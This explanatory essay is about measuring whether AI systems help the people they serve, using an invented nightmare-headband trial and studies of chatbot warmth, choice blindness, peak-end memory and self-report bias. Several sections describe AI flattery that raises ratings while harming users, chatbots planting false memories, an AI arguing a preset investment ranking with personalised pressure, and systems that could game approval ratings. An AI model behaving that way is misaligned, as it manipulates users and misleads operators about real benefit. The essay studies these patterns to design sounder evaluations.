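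The limits in the third condition come from what the sleeper agreed to beforehand and from principles like those of the dream engineers. They apply even when everyone is pleased, so a sleeper who hears an unapproved voice does not count as served, even if she says afterwards that she doesn't mind. Otherwise the company could break its promises and rely on gratitude to excuse it. But limits can exclude only what somebody thought of in advance. A system that tries many combinations of approved sounds may find one that keeps a sleeper calm by making her dreams dull, or one that reminds her of a person nobody had mentioned. The limits forbid neither, and the sleeper can object only if the company notices the pattern and includes it in the disclosure.

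## How to ask people whether an experience was good

The endorsement criterion in the nightmare trial depends largely on what the sleepers say, so the company has to design its interview as carefully as it would a sensor. The wording alone can change the result. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) recounts that a large early study found dreams after only 7% of awakenings from non-REM sleep, whereas later work found experiences after up to 70%. The dream researcher Foulkes thought the questions partly explained such differences. He replaced "What were you dreaming?" with "What was going through your mind?", which also invites people to report thoughts and faint images they might not call a dream.

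### Six questions in one

"Was it good?" is an even looser question. People can take it to mean any of these:

1. Was it pleasant?
2. Do you want it again?
3. Did it help?
4. Did it bring you closer to the goal you set yourself?
5. Do you accept how the system did it?
6. Knowing all this, would you choose it again?

The first question is about liking and the second is about wanting. Of these six answers, the endorsement criterion uses only those about the sleeper's own goal and about how the system did it. The criterion also requires her to approve of how she has changed, so that needs a separate question.

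A sleeper in the invented trial could answer yes or no to these questions in almost any combination. She may hate the evening rehearsals and still have fewer nightmares. She may want the headband every night because she is afraid of what will happen without it. Her dreams may have become calmer while her dread of bedtime, the reason she joined, is as bad as ever. She may accept everything the system did and still not choose the month again, because she thinks rehearsal alone would have helped as much.

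"Did it help?" should also be split into separate questions about each kind of improvement. For example, someone can have half as many nightmares and find each one just as frightening, and a question about frequency alone would miss that. In *Telephone‐guided imagery rehearsal therapy for nightmares*, Lancee, Effting and Kunze (2020) randomly assigned 70 people with nightmares to imagery rehearsal with telephone support or to a waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, treatment improved nightmare frequency by 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), distress by 0.75 and insomnia by 1.12. With only 70 people, the differences between these figures may be due to chance.

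### A trial in which liking and wanting came apart

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues repeatedly asked the same people several of these questions to find out what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They varied this behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. Theirs made the model more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and showed interest in the user. They used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (very warm).

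In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of these models for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person's model strength, conversation topic (personal matters or British politics), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

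After each conversation in the main trial, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. On Fridays they also rated statements about attachment, such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the two warm models than for the two cold ones.

| What people rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm models minus cold models |
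|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no significant difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The averages don't show how responses changed over time. In the first conversation, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points because they had come to find the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of the week increased by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Feeling understood might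 have justified the growing attachment, but that feeling fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked below maximum warmth, at a strength of +0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. A company that tested only the two extremes would have missed the version that had the strongest effect on these measures.

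Kirk and colleagues also gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The warm models made no discernible difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit was probably tiny. People who had talked about personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the political group had improved and the personal group had not changed. The personal conversations may have taken up time without doing harm, but this comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the different trials.

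At the end, participants heard that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to their model, which took extra time for no extra pay, or finish at once. In the main trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation. But on average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm models than to the cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest model.

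To see whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals, Kirk and colleagues compared each person's trend in liking with their trend in sadness at the end of the week, which they used as the measure of wanting. Both increased in 45.2% of people and declined in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more without wanting it more, and 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. This last pattern appeared in about one more person for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed personal topics with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one.

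The classification counts any upward or downward trend, however small, and people can be sad about an ending for healthy reasons. Strong habits aren't unique to AI companions either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Wanting something again is therefore poor evidence of benefit or harm unless the operator also knows what the person gets out of it.

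Any single rating in the main trial would have misled an operator. Engagement scores on the first day were much higher for the warm models, but the helpfulness scores showed no difference. An operator could have mistaken sadness on the last Friday for a sign that the conversations had been valuable. A general question at the end would not have helped either, because 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

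### Asking during a dream

The earliest time to ask is while the system is acting. A chatbot's operator can do this easily, although the question interrupts the conversation and the answer covers only the current moment. Asking a sleeping person is much harder. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) reports doing so with lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming. Four laboratories taught 36 people to answer questions with eye movements or facial muscles. Once a sleeper signalled that a lucid dream had begun, the researchers asked simple sums or yes-or-no questions using speech, light, tones or touch. One man, asked during a nap to subtract 6 from 8, answered within three seconds by moving his eyes left and right twice.

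This worked only occasionally. Participants signalled a lucid dream in 26% of 57 sessions. The researchers tried to communicate 158 times during those dreams, and got a correct answer in 18.4% of attempts, a wrong one in 3.2%, an unclear signal in 17.7% and no response in 60.1%. All 29 correct answers came from six people. These answers were very unlikely to be accidental, since 379 attempts during non-lucid REM sleep produced only one correct answer.

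Konkoly and colleagues suggest that dreamers could one day signal their preferences and have the cues adjusted during the dream. In the nightmare example, the system could ask "Is this pleasant?" and change the sound if the dreamer answered no. Experimenters can check a dreamer's answer to a sum, but nobody could check an answer about pleasantness. Some participants answered yes with a muscle used for smiling and no with one used for frowning. This code wouldn't suit the invented system because a dreamer might smile or frown at the dream itself. Lucidity also changes the experience, because a nightmare is less frightening to someone who knows they are dreaming. The invented company could use the method with a few experienced lucid dreamers, but not to evaluate 300 ordinary sleepers.

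The method also helps check what people report after waking. One participant correctly signalled "4" when asked for 4 minus 0, but later said the question had been 4 plus 0. Others remembered a different answer from the one they had given, or didn't remember the exchange at all.

### Asking on waking

Most dream research relies on waking people and asking at once. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, did this with seven volunteers over 44 nights. A sound woke them every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever their stage of sleep, and an interviewer asked over an intercom what had last been going through their minds. The volunteers could describe an experience, say they had had one but forgotten what it was, or say there had been none. The interviewer asked further questions only when they could describe an experience,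 such as how long it had lasted, how rich it was and whether they had controlled it.

Asking only about the last experience shortens the time between the dream and the report. Volunteers could describe an experience after 77% of awakenings from REM sleep and 34% of those from non-REM sleep. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures of about 85% and 40–60%. Someone who reports nothing may not have dreamed or may have forgotten the dream. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* points out that an event later in the day can bring back a dream that seemed lost in the morning.

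Across the 69 studies in Stucky's review, people recalled less when woken by an alarm than by hearing their name, and more at home than in a laboratory. The studies differed in many other ways, so these effects are uncertain. The company should still wake everyone by the same method, because otherwise a difference between the groups might come from how they were woken.

Frequent awakenings would be poorly suited to testing a treatment for bad sleep. Siclari and colleagues' volunteers slept about five hours a night and lay awake for almost two hours after first falling asleep. The invented company could ask for volunteers to be woken twice on one night, once early and once late, and rely on ordinary morning reports for everyone else. Because it has promised to limit extra awakenings, it needs separate permission for these and has to record them separately from those the sounds cause.

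### Asking after the session, after the washout and months later

People can still describe the experience in detail at the end of a session or of the whole month. But the experience may still be affecting their mood, and they may also be reacting to its ending, as the jump in sadness in the last week of the chatbot trial suggests. A diary makes the final interview less dependent on how they feel at that moment. *The cathartic dream* reports that patients in the Geneva nightmare trial kept a dream diary for two weeks before treatment and during the two weeks of treatment at home. The company could likewise compare what each sleeper wrote before and during the month, without asking her to remember how bad things used to be.

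After the washout, the sleeper can judge how she lives without the headband. By then she will have forgotten most individual nights, so the company can give her back her diary before she answers. Otherwise she would have to judge the month by the two or three nights she remembers.

Asking months later is the only way to find out whether a benefit lasts. But by then a new job or a separation may have affected someone's sleep more than a sleep headband did, and many people no longer reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and approached them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. The paper corrects for the missing replies statistically, but nobody knows whether the 743 who didn't answer had lost interest or were doing badly.

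### Scoring a person's own goal

The nightmare company's criterion requires each sleeper to reach a goal she set before the first night. Sleepers set different goals, so the company needs a consistent way to score them. It could use goal attainment scaling, which is common in rehabilitation. As *Study protocol for The GOAL Trial* describes it, the person names one or more goals and records how things stand now. She and the interviewer then describe five possible outcomes for each goal, scored from −2 to +2, and may give more important goals a greater weight. At follow-up, they check which description fits.

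An invented sleeper who dreads going to bed might agree on these levels:

| Score | Evenings in the past week when she went to bed without dread |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0 or 1 |
| −1 | 2 or 3 (as before the trial) |
| 0 | 4 or 5 (the outcome she is aiming for) |
| +1 | 6 |
| +2 | 7 |

The levels differ only in the number of evenings. *Use of Goal Attainment Scaling to Measure Educational and Rehabilitation Improvements* recommends varying only one thing between levels. If the levels also mentioned sleeping pills, it would be hard to decide how to count an evening when the person felt no dread but had taken a pill.

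The scores for all of a person's goals combine into one number:

$$T = 50 + \frac{10\sum w_i x_i}{\sqrt{0.7\sum w_i^2 + 0.3\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for goal $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The denominator adjusts for the number of goals and for the tendency of a person's goals to improve together. The formula assumes a correlation of 0.3 between goal scores. If each goal's score also has a standard deviation of 1, the denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. $T$ then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a large group that meets its expectations on average.

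Suppose the sleeper also wants to get back to sleep within half an hour after a nightmare, and both goals have a weight of 1. She does better than expected on the first (+1) and exactly as expected on the second (0). The weighted sum is 1, so the numerator is 10. The denominator is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4} = \sqrt{2.6}$, or about 1.61. Dividing gives 6.2, so $T$ is about 56.2.

If she had scored +1 and −1, $T$ would be 50, as if she had reached both goals, even though she would have made no progress on one of them. The company should therefore use $T$ to compare groups, but check each goal separately when it applies the endorsement criterion, which requires a sleeper to score at least 0 on every goal she set.

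A score of 50 can also mean different things in different trials. In *The GOAL Trial*, it means the person has met all her goals. But the VISTA trial, which *The responsiveness of goal attainment scaling using just one goal* analyses, put each patient's starting condition at 0, so a patient who didn't change would score 50. An operator has to say which version it used. Putting the starting condition at −1, as in the table, leaves room to record that someone got worse.

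The method is easy to manipulate. *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* notes that the expected mean and spread assume that people set their goals without bias. If the company's staff nudge sleepers towards modest goals, the average score rises without anyone sleeping better. Someone without a stake in the result should help set the goals before anyone knows who will get the real sounds, so that overly easy goals raise both groups' scores alike. Weighting the goals equally removes another way to influence the scores. *Feasibility of Goal Attainment Scaling as a patient-reported outcome measure* reports that current practice already favours equal weights because they make scoring simpler.

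### A question sheet for the nightmare trial

The invented company can fit everything it needs on a short sheet:

| When | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every morning | What was the last thing going through your mind before you woke up? | Own words; something, but I've forgotten what; nothing |
| Every morning | If you remember a dream, how distressing was it, and how pleasant? | Two ratings from 0 to 10; I don't remember one |
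| Every morning | Did anything in the dream seem connected with the sounds? | Yes; no; not sure |
| Once a week | If it were entirely up to you, how much would you want to wear the headband tonight? | 0 to 10 |
| After the washout | On how many of the past seven evenings did you go to bed without dread? (each sleeper has her own goals here) | 0 to 7 |
| After the washout | Compared with before the trial, how are your nightmares, your sleep and your days? | Much worse to much better, for each |
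| After disclosure | Do you approve or disapprove of how you have changed? | Approve; disapprove; not sure; I haven't changed |
| After disclosure | Do you accept or reject the way the system did it? Should it have done anything differently? | Accept; reject; not sure; own words |
| After disclosure | Knowing all this, would you choose the same month again, rehearsal without the headband, or neither? | One of the three; not sure |

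The morning questions start with an open one so that the sleeper describes the dream before a scale or a mention of sounds can suggest an answer. The question about sounds resembles one in *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states*, where participants said on waking whether their dream was related to the experimental stimuli. The sleeper rates distress and pleasantness separately because a dream can be both frightening and thrilling, or neither.

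A sleeper who answers "not sure" about the change or the method doesn't count as endorsing it. The last question isn't part of the criterion, but if a sleeper approves of everything and still wouldn't choose the month again, the interviewer should ask why. The sleeper may have noticed a drawback that the other questions didn't cover.

### Who asks, and what people know when they answer

People who have spoken to the same friendly employee every week may not want to disappoint her, so someone from outside the company should conduct the final interview. Before disclosure, the interviewer also shouldn't know which group the sleeper was in. The interviewer can record the answers about goals and sleep before opening the file that describes what the headband did.

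If a companion chatbot asks its own users about itself, the attachment that the operator wants to measure can also affect the answers. A separate, plainly worded form avoids this. Operators may still want a chatbot to do the interviews because it is cheap and people talk to it freely. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts with their model, the average was 68.2 out of 100, and it was higher for the warm models.

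Complete anonymity isn't possible, because the company has to connect each sleeper's review with the goal she set at the start. But an outside organisation can keep the names, remove identifying details from written comments, and give the company answers labelled with codes instead of names. Before they answer, sleepers need to know about this arrangement and that they won't lose their payment or later access to the headband if they give a bad review.

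Disclosure has to cover each sleeper's own nights, including that the system chose her sounds to lower her morning rating. "We used personalised audio" would tell her almost nothing. Telling her during the month, though, could change her ratings. Kirk and colleagues explained their research aims to participants at the end of the study, which is reasonable in an experiment. They don't report whether participants, once they knew, accepted how the researchers had set the model's warmth, and even someone who rated the model highly every day might have minded.

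If the company writes the explanation like an advertisement, it can bias the sleeper's verdict, so an outsider should write or check the text. The interviewer should ask the sleeper to describe in her own words what the system did. If she can't, her approval isn't yet informed. She should also have a few days to think before she answers.

### People who cannot answer or do not remember

Some of the people an AI is meant to serve can't complete such an interview, such as young children or people with severe disabilities. Their families and carers can still set goals for them. *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement* used goal attainment scaling with people who have Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder that severely limits speech and movement. The researchers defined each level of attainment in advance and made it as observable as possible.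 They put the starting point at −1, leaving room below it, because people with the syndrome can deteriorate.

Reaching goals that others set for people doesn't show that those people endorse the result, so an operator should report the two separately. It should also look for whatever the person can express. Someone with dementia may be unable to judge the past month but still able to say that a sound is unpleasant now, and a child who keeps pulling off a headband is showing that they don't want to wear it again.

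People who forget their dreams pose a different problem, because a careless form counts forgotten dreams as successes. Suppose someone has a dream with a distress rating of 7 every night for a week but remembers it on only four mornings. If the app records the other three mornings as 0, her weekly average is 4. That is the same drop from 7 to 4 as in the invented trial, although her dreams haven't changed. The sheet therefore has a separate answer for not remembering, and the company should report how often people chose it next to the average distress of the dreams they remembered.

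## Where people's own reports mislead

Careful wording and timing, like those in the invented company's question sheet, don't guarantee correct answers. A sleeper can be honest and still be wrong about what helped her, how the month felt as a whole, or how bad things were beforehand, and each of these errors needs its own check. Such errors also affect ordinary medicine and teaching, but a system that learns from ratings can get higher ratings because of them, without anyone intending it.

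### Causes that people cannot observe

People readily explain why they chose something or why they feel better. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that these explanations often come from general beliefs about causes, not from observing one's own mind. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

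People also cite causes that had no effect. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw was running in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

A sleeper in the invented trial could make either mistake. She may credit the sound of rain for her calmer nights because rain seems soothing, when the evening rehearsals or an earlier bedtime were the cause. A chatbot user who says talking things through helped may be right, but would probably say the same if time alone had helped.

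One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggests a way to check such explanations. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. An outsider could therefore have guessed the readers' explanations. The invented company could describe its programme to people who have never worn the headband and ask them what would help most. If their guesses match the sleepers' explanations, the company shouldn't treat those explanations as evidence of what worked, and would have to vary the sounds at random to find out what did.

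Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They expect people to report a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible, so a sleeper who blames a bad night on a loud noise from the headband is probably right.

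### Defending a choice that one did not make

People can give reasons for a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% when the count included swaps they reported noticing only afterwards. Even with unlimited time and two very different faces, they noticed no more than 27% at once.

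Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so their real preference sometimes still influenced their explanation. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

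Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain why people fail to report the swaps. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants weren't just afraid to say something odd was going on. The same group later swapped samples of food and tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps, although they had just tasted or smelled what they preferred. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments, reports that many people miss such swaps even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. Most of these choices are minor, though, and people may be better at noticing changes to their most important wishes.

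Chatbots that remember earlier conversations could produce the same effect by accident. If one wrongly tells a user that she wanted to see less of her sister, she may accept this and give reasons for it. Similarly, if the invented company's app paraphrases "go to bed without dread" as "feel relaxed about sleep", the user may defend the easier goal as her own. At the final interview, she should first write down her goal from memory. The interviewer can then compare it with her original wording, kept by an outside organisation, and ask her about any difference.

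### Memories shaped by the worst moment and the end

When people judge a past experience, its worst moment and its end count for far more than its length. In a randomised trial published in 2003, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested whether doctors could make use of this with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the tube in place at the end, which prolonged the discomfort but made the final moments less painful. These patients remembered the whole examination as slightly less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 for the other patients. They were also somewhat more likely to come back for another.

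A system that controls the end of an experience can therefore earn better ratings without improving the rest. A chatbot could end every conversation with a compliment. The invented system could learn to play its gentlest sound just before the alarm without reducing the nightmares at 3 a.m. To detect this, the company could compare the morning ratings with reports from volunteers woken early in the night. It could also turn off the sounds for the last hour of sleep on randomly chosen nights. If the ratings get worse again only on those nights, the system has mainly improved the endings.

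A milder memory still has value. The colonoscopy takes minutes, but the patient may remember it for years, and a milder memory can protect people's health by bringing them back for a useful examination. Much of the harm from nightmares also comes after waking, when the person remembers them and dreads the next night. The company can count a milder memory as a benefit, as long as it doesn't claim to have made the dreams themselves calmer.

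### Standards that change

The psychologist George Howard and his colleagues came across response shift in the 1970s, when they evaluated training courses that seemed to make people worse. After a course meant to reduce dogmatism, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than they had before it. The course had taught them what dogmatism was, and they now recognised it in themselves.

Howard's remedy was the retrospective pre-test. After the course, people rate themselves twice, once as they are now and once as they now think they were at the start. Both ratings use the later standard, so the difference between them should show the real change. Suppose someone in a sleep trial rated her dread of bedtime as 6 before the trial and 5 after it, a 1-point improvement. Now that she knows what a calm evening is like, she thinks her earlier dread deserved a 9, so by her new standard she has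 improved by 4 points.

But this method relies on memory, which can hide a change. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. People who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had always held their new opinion, while a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. If the invented system changed a sleeper's attitude in this way, a retrospective pre-test would show no change.

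People can also remember an improvement that never happened. Conway and Ross reported in 1984 on a study-skills course that didn't raise students' grades. The students who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course seem effective. People who expect a treatment to help may likewise exaggerate how bad things were before it.

Alternatively, each sleeper could rate the same short account of a stranger's bad night, known as an anchoring vignette, before and after the trial. If her ratings of the account and of her own nights both drop from 7 to 4, a change in her standard could explain the whole improvement. If she still gives the account a 7 while her rating of her own nights drops, her nights have probably improved. The method assumes that she judges the stranger's night by the same standard as her own, but she may have become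 more tolerant only of her own bad nights.

### Answers given to please

Patients are often reluctant to criticise a therapist in person, and people are similarly polite to computers. Nass, Moon and Carney reported in 1999 that people rated a computer they had worked with more favourably when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on another computer or on paper. Users have more reason to be polite to an AI companion with a name and a friendly voice than they had with a 1990s desktop computer.

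An operator can measure this effect as well as try to avoid it. The invented company could randomly assign half of the sleepers to answer a question in its app and the other half to answer it on an outside organisation's form. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates how much answering in the app raises the ratings. It doesn't measure the effect of a general wish to please researchers, or to feel that a month of effort was worthwhile. An interviewer can make criticism easier by asking what the worst thing about the month was, instead of whether anything was wrong.

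### Memories that a conversation changes

Forgetting can lead people to report better nights than they had, and a conversation can give them memories of things that never happened. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned them about it. Some questions contained a false detail. People questioned by a language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a questionnaire. The chatbot misled people in 36.4% of their answers. A week later, the number of false memories had not fallen.

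The researchers planted the false details on purpose, but a companion can ask leading questions even if nobody intended it to. "How did he make you feel small this time?" assumes that he did. If the invented app asks "Was the forest peaceful again?" before the sleeper has described her dream, she may remember a peaceful forest. The operator should save people's first account before the system comments on it, and compare it with what they remember weeks later. It can also search the transcripts for details that the system mentioned before the person did.

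### Help that people valued and that did not help

In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, social workers tried to keep boys out of crime. The study randomly assigned one boy from each of 253 matched pairs to receive help. For about five years, counsellors visited these boys and their families, and many of the boys also got tutoring, medical care or places at summer camps. Joan McCord traced the participants 30 years later and published the results in 1978. About two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questions said the programme had helped them, and many remembered their counsellors fondly.

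McCord found no sign that the counselling had helped. The treated men were as likely as the others to have committed crimes, and those who had were more likely to have reoffended. They also more often showed signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and tended to die younger. Because she compared the groups on many outcomes, some of these differences may be due to chance. The complete lack of benefit is harder to attribute to chance, and the men could hardly have noticed it, since none of them knew how he would have turned out without a counsellor.

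Trials of psychological debriefing found a similar pattern. In debriefing, a counsellor takes someone through a traumatic event in detail soon afterwards, often in a single session, to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. In a trial published in 1997, Bisson and colleagues randomly assigned people with burns to debriefing or no debriefing. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed group had the disorder, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed patients had worse burns and were more distressed at the start, which may explain part of the difference. In 2000, Carlier and colleagues reported that police officers were highly satisfied with debriefing but six months later were no better off than officers who hadn't had it. A Cochrane review of the randomised trials found no evidence that a single session prevents the disorder.

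Most people gradually recover from a trauma, so someone who has had a kind and attentive debriefing session may credit it for a recovery that would have happened anyway. But self-reports also helped to show that debriefing failed, because clinicians diagnose post-traumatic stress mainly by asking people about their symptoms. People could describe their nightmares and anxiety well enough for the trials to compare the groups, even though they couldn't tell what the session had contributed.

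### What users approve of in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They could seldom tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. An AI creates this potential when it tells a user exactly what to write in every message to their girlfriend, even if the user would have written much the same.

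One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The stronger model also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted a message they had sent. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

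Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common kind of severe case, but it occurred in only 0.076% of conversations. It typically arose because the AI enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. An operator whose product deals mostly with feelings should therefore expect a higher rate than the overall average.

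To find out what users thought, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in each category with the share in the whole sample:

| Kind of distortion | How it can arise | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
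|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms or creates a false belief | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions to the AI | Above average | Well below average |

Users who adopted false beliefs still tended to approve, which makes sense because they didn't know the beliefs were false. In the larger sample, most such users kept believing what the AI had confirmed, even after acting on it. Others sent messages the AI had drafted and soon regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

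The researchers identified the cases in the last two rows partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. The low approval in these rows therefore doesn't show that people notice when a system has led them to act against their values. Someone who never noticed the problem, or noticed it a month later, doesn't appear in these rows. Sharma and colleagues believe their counts of actual harm are probably too low for the same reason.

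The paper lists several other caveats. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and a thumbs up applies to the whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The classifiers make mistakes, and the analysis doesn't follow users from one conversation to the next. The data show that approval and the potential for harm can occur together, but not that users liked these conversations because of that potential. An operator still can't use a high approval rate as evidence that such harm is absent, and a system trained on approval could learn to cause more of it.

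### Advice that changes decisions but not ratings

An experiment can separate influence from liking more clearly than chat records can. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American adults with stock-market experience rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the available information didn't favour any one order. The researchers told the AI in advance which of the six possible rankings to defend, whatever the participant thought.

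The AI used the same facts about the companies for everyone, but for a random half of the participants it related its arguments to details of their lives, such as their job, income, household and values. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their rankings moved further towards the AI's. The AI also matched its tone to the personality of half the participants, chosen independently of the first half, but this had no reliable effect on their decisions.

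The personal arguments did not detectably change how people rated the AI's answers, correctness, intelligence, likeability, competence or morality, or how much they wanted to use it again. Anyone looking only at these seven ratings would have concluded that the two versions were equivalent. People who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they thought its advice less correct.

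However, participants did notice the AI's influence, though this didn't stop them from following it. Those who got personal arguments said the AI had influenced them more, averaging 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.46. They had also noticed that it was using information about them. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can identify an influence that is noticeable and plausible. An AI's repeated mentions of someone's salary are easier to notice than the position of a stocking on a table.

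The decisions were hypothetical and followed a single conversation of at most ten minutes. Personal arguments made no difference on one measure, how likely people said they were to invest in each company. Several rankings were reasonable, so moving towards the AI's wasn't necessarily a mistake. The operator of a companion chatbot could still use the design by having users write down what they intend to do about a quarrel before and after the conversation, and asking separately how much the chatbot influenced them. If their intentions changed a lot but their ratings of its influence didn't, that would be a reason to look at what the chatbot had argued.

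### Liking for flattery

Flattery from an AI tends to raise its ratings while harming the people it flatters. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, 1,604 people read or received advice about conflicts with other people, including real conflicts from their own lives. Those whose AI took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. People may therefore be most satisfied with advice that prolongs a quarrel, even when they asked how to end it.

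In 2025, Rathje and colleagues tested flattering and disagreeing chatbots on political topics with 3,285 people. The flattering chatbots made participants more extreme and more certain of their views. Participants still preferred these chatbots and considered them unbiased, while they considered the disagreeing ones biased. An operator can't rely on users to report flattery, because users mistake it for good judgement.

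People also misjudge which AI has persuaded them. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Eder and colleagues in which people thought a model that shared their opinions was the most persuasive, although it changed their opinions least. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which users felt more emotional trust in the financial adviser that gave worse advice.

Users may not know whether a chatbot's advice was flattering, so checks for flattery should not depend on whether they felt flattered. An operator can present the same quarrel to the chatbot twice, once from each person's side, and see whether it tells both that they are right. The operator can also ask users some weeks later about things they do know, such as whether they are speaking to a sister again after a quarrel.

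### Why reports still count

None of this justifies ignoring what people say. Only the sleeper knows how a dream felt, and anyone proposing another measure of distress first has to show that it agrees with what people report. Many of the experiments also depended on self-reports. Johansson and colleagues had to ask people which face they preferred before they could show that those people defended the wrong one.

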